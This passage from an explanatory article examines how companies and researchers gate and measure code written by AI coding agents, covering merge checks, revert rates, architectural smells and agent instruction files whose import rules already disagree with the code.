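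Despite these rules, few checks block a merge, and the team often reruns a flaky test instead of letting it hold up a change. Lopopolo explains that agents produce code much faster than people can attend to it, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that this would be irresponsible for a team that produces less code. Background agents look for code that breaks conventions and then open pull requests to fix it. The engineers used to spend every Friday on this work.

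If a fault makes a test fail half the time, the test has a 50% chance of passing a single run, but an 88% chance of passing at least one of three ($1 - 0.5^3 \approx 0.88$). It is safer to rerun the test on the old code as well, because a test that fails there too is probably flaky for some other reason.

### When blocking is worth the delay

| Company | Order of checks | What blocks | Retries | Main figures reported |
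|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Build, repeated runs, coverage, engineer | Any failed filter | No repairs, but many new attempts | Survival at each filter, acceptance by engineers |
| Spotify | Format, build and tests, then LLM judge, then CI | Any failed verifier | No limit given | Vetoes and recoveries |
| Stripe | Local linters, selected tests in CI, engineers | Engineers decide after the last CI run | One repair after CI | Merged changes per week |
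| OpenAI | Linters, structural tests, reviews by agents | Few checks | Until the agent reviewers are satisfied | Lines of code, merged changes |

All four run cheap automatic checks before asking for human attention, but they disagree about how much should block a change. Much of the disagreement comes down to costs. Let $s$ be the share of a check's failures that reveal a real fault, $H$ the extra harm if such a fault is merged, and $D$ the cost of delaying a correct change. Blocking is worthwhile on average if

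$$sH > (1-s)D.$$

If only one failure in ten is real, the harm from a fault, $H$, has to be more than nine times the loss from a delay, $D$, to justify the delay. Lopopolo argues that $H$ is small when agents can fix a fault quickly and $D$ is large when they would otherwise wait. That may well be right for a test version of a product with hundreds of users inside the company. Stripe's code handles over a trillion dollars of payments a year, so a fault there could do far more harm.

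The argument for merging first also depends on someone noticing the fault. Candidate E would take a minute to fix, but the shop would lose money until it discovered the problem, and the customers who profited would have no reason to report it.

### What the company reports leave out

None of these reports compares a team using the pipeline with a similar team working without it. Spotify says its agents often produce code that doesn't work when they lack feedback loops, but it doesn't give failure rates with or without them. OpenAI estimates that its team took a tenth of the time it would have needed to write the code by hand, but nobody built the same product by hand for comparison.

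Companies also choose which projects to write about. The fourth part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes how one team moved thousands of dataset users to new versions and saved an estimated ten weeks of engineering. This example shows what the agent can do but gives little evidence of how often such projects succeed.

The main weakness of these reports is that they don't give false-accept rates. A count of merged changes includes incorrect changes as well as correct ones. Meta's figures are the most informative because they include what each filter discarded, but its 73% figure measures only what engineers were willing to accept.

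Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's account. She finds that its measures concentrate on keeping the code maintainable and that it lacks any verification of what the product does. She also points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Lopopolo describes Codex opening the application in a browser to reproduce bugs and confirm fixes, so the team checks some behaviour, but he doesn't report how often those checks miss a fault.

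### Failed checks and rejected pull requests

Public repositories include failures that a company might not report. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests opened by five coding agents in GitHub projects. The data end on August 1, 2025 (*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, 2026), so they describe much older agents than today's. Projects merged 71% of the pull requests overall, with rates ranging from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for Codex.

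A failed CI check reduced the chance of a merge surprisingly little. Each additional failure lowered the odds by about 15%, so a pull request with a 71% chance of being merged would still have about a 68% chance after one more failure and 61% after three. Many of these checks therefore probably warned developers without blocking the merge. However, the estimate assumes that every extra failure has the same effect, and the first may matter more than the tenth. It also counts only failures on the last commit, not those the agent had already fixed.

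Ehsani and colleagues then read a sample of 600 rejected pull requests to find the main reason for each rejection.

| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human review | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| CI or test failure | 99 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Incorrect code | 19 |
| Incomplete code | 15 |
| Other | 35 |
| No longer accessible | 38 |

Automatic checks account for about three-quarters of the rejections that were due to the code itself (99 of 133). Wrong code that passes CI may not be rare, since nobody had really looked at the code in the largest group.

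Some rejections are unrelated to the code. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 21 rejected fixes to CI failures and 23 to problems with the agent's provider, such as request limits. A rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of how often agents write faulty code, and it can't measure how many faults are in merged code.

### Why few reverts don't mean few faults

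If a pipeline let through more faulty code, a team might revert (undo) changes more often. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026; not the SWE-Gate team) looked for an increase in reverts at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

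The company reached its target. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By a cautious estimate, using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. It is unclear from the study how much of the remaining increase was also due to AI. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly.

This share differs from the share of changes that were later reverted. He and colleagues counted the pull requests that undo earlier work, without linking each one to the change it undid. The study estimates that developers made about 1.4 times as many of these pull requests in April 2026, but total output grew faster, by 1.8 times. It also finds that pull requests labelled as AI-written were less likely to be reverts. This finding is about who writes reverts, so it doesn't show that AI-written changes last longer.

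Even a perfect count of reverted changes would miss most kinds of false accept. A fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of fixing the fault. In the following invented example, the share of changes that are reverted stays the same while the code gets worse.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Merged changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
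| Faulty changes | 50 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| Faults that someone notices | 20 | 40 |
| Changes reverted | 10 (1%) | 20 (1%) |
| Faults that nobody notices | 30 | 160 |

The table assumes that people notice 40% of the faults before and 20% after. A fall is plausible because people at the company now read less of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review grew from about 19% to 84%, but the study doesn't measure how many faults those reviews caught.

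Human reviewers write fewer comments elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026, comments per thousand lines had dropped to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI and to 46% for the others. The drop is consistent with less careful reading, but it could also mean that the code needs fewer comments.

Agents can also make it easier to fix a fault than to revert the change that caused it. At the company, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than output as a whole. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change, which is mildly reassuring. But the study had no data on which files each change touched, and some faults take much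 longer than two weeks to appear.

He and his colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that there may still be hidden drawbacks. The revert data cannot support a much stronger conclusion.

### Architecture after a project adopts agents

Growing output can also distort measures of architecture. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, compared 74 Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of using them. They followed each project for 13 months and counted architectural smells, which are patterns of dependency that tend to make software hard to change. Most of the smells were dependency cycles.

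After adoption, the number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7% relative to the other projects. But the agents had not improved the architecture. The number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%), while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. A project with 300 smells in 100,000 lines has 3.0 per thousand, and if it grows to 112,800 lines with the same 300 smells, it has only 2.7. (The study's statistical method makes the reported fall smaller than in this example.)

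The result is still favorable to agents, because code smells didn't increase in proportion to the extra code. The number of smells may still have changed, since the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%. The study follows projects for only six months after adoption, and the analysis tool ran out of memory on some of the largest projects.

Code-level warnings may behave differently from architectural smells, which did not keep pace with the amount of code. Larsen and Moghaddam cite an earlier study of 806 projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, in which static analysis warnings rose by 30% and the amount of code by 28.6%.

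A smell count also can't replace an import rule. Candidate C adds a link from a handler to the database, which the shop's rule forbids. The link creates no cycle, because the database imports nothing from the handlers, so a tool that checks only for general patterns has no basis for reporting it.

### Instruction files that don't match the code

Some projects put such rules in their instruction files for agents, but these files can contain mistakes. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found 207 instances of six common mistakes in the files of 100 popular projects. Even a clearly written rule may not match the code.

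Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, tested this in 3,346 open-source projects. They checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders are and 184 rules about which parts of a program may import which others.

The statements about files were mostly accurate. A program couldn't find 5.3% of the paths, but many of those were examples or generated files, and the researchers estimate that 2.2% were real errors. When moving a file made a statement wrong, developers or their agents corrected it 61% of the time, usually in the same commit (a recorded set of changes).

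The import rules were less reliable. At least 33 of the 184 (18%) were already broken on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers found missed violations in 5 of 40 rules that had seemed to hold. In most cases the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. One rule banned a Go library from business code that already imported it 107 times. Such rules seem to describe the architecture a team wants, though few of the files make this clear.

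This causes trouble when a team turns a written rule into a gate. Suppose five old handlers in the shop import the database directly. A gate that checks the whole codebase would reject every change, including correct ones. A better gate compares the imports before and after each change and blocks only new violations. It would reject C without blocking unrelated changes, and the team could fix the five old handlers later.

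Ghimire and Damian used the same before-and-after comparison to count new violations in 7,480 commits that touched code covered by a rule. Of the 1,728 commits with visible signs of a coding agent, 5 (0.29%) broke a rule, compared with 9 of the other 5,752 (0.16%). With only 14 violations, this difference could easily be due to chance. They estimate that a reliable comparison would need about 54,000 commits.

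Both rates are far below the 34% of working repairs that broke a stated rule in SWE-Gate, where every task was designed to invite a violation. An import gate in daily use will therefore pass nearly every change, so its rejection rate is a poor measure of its value.
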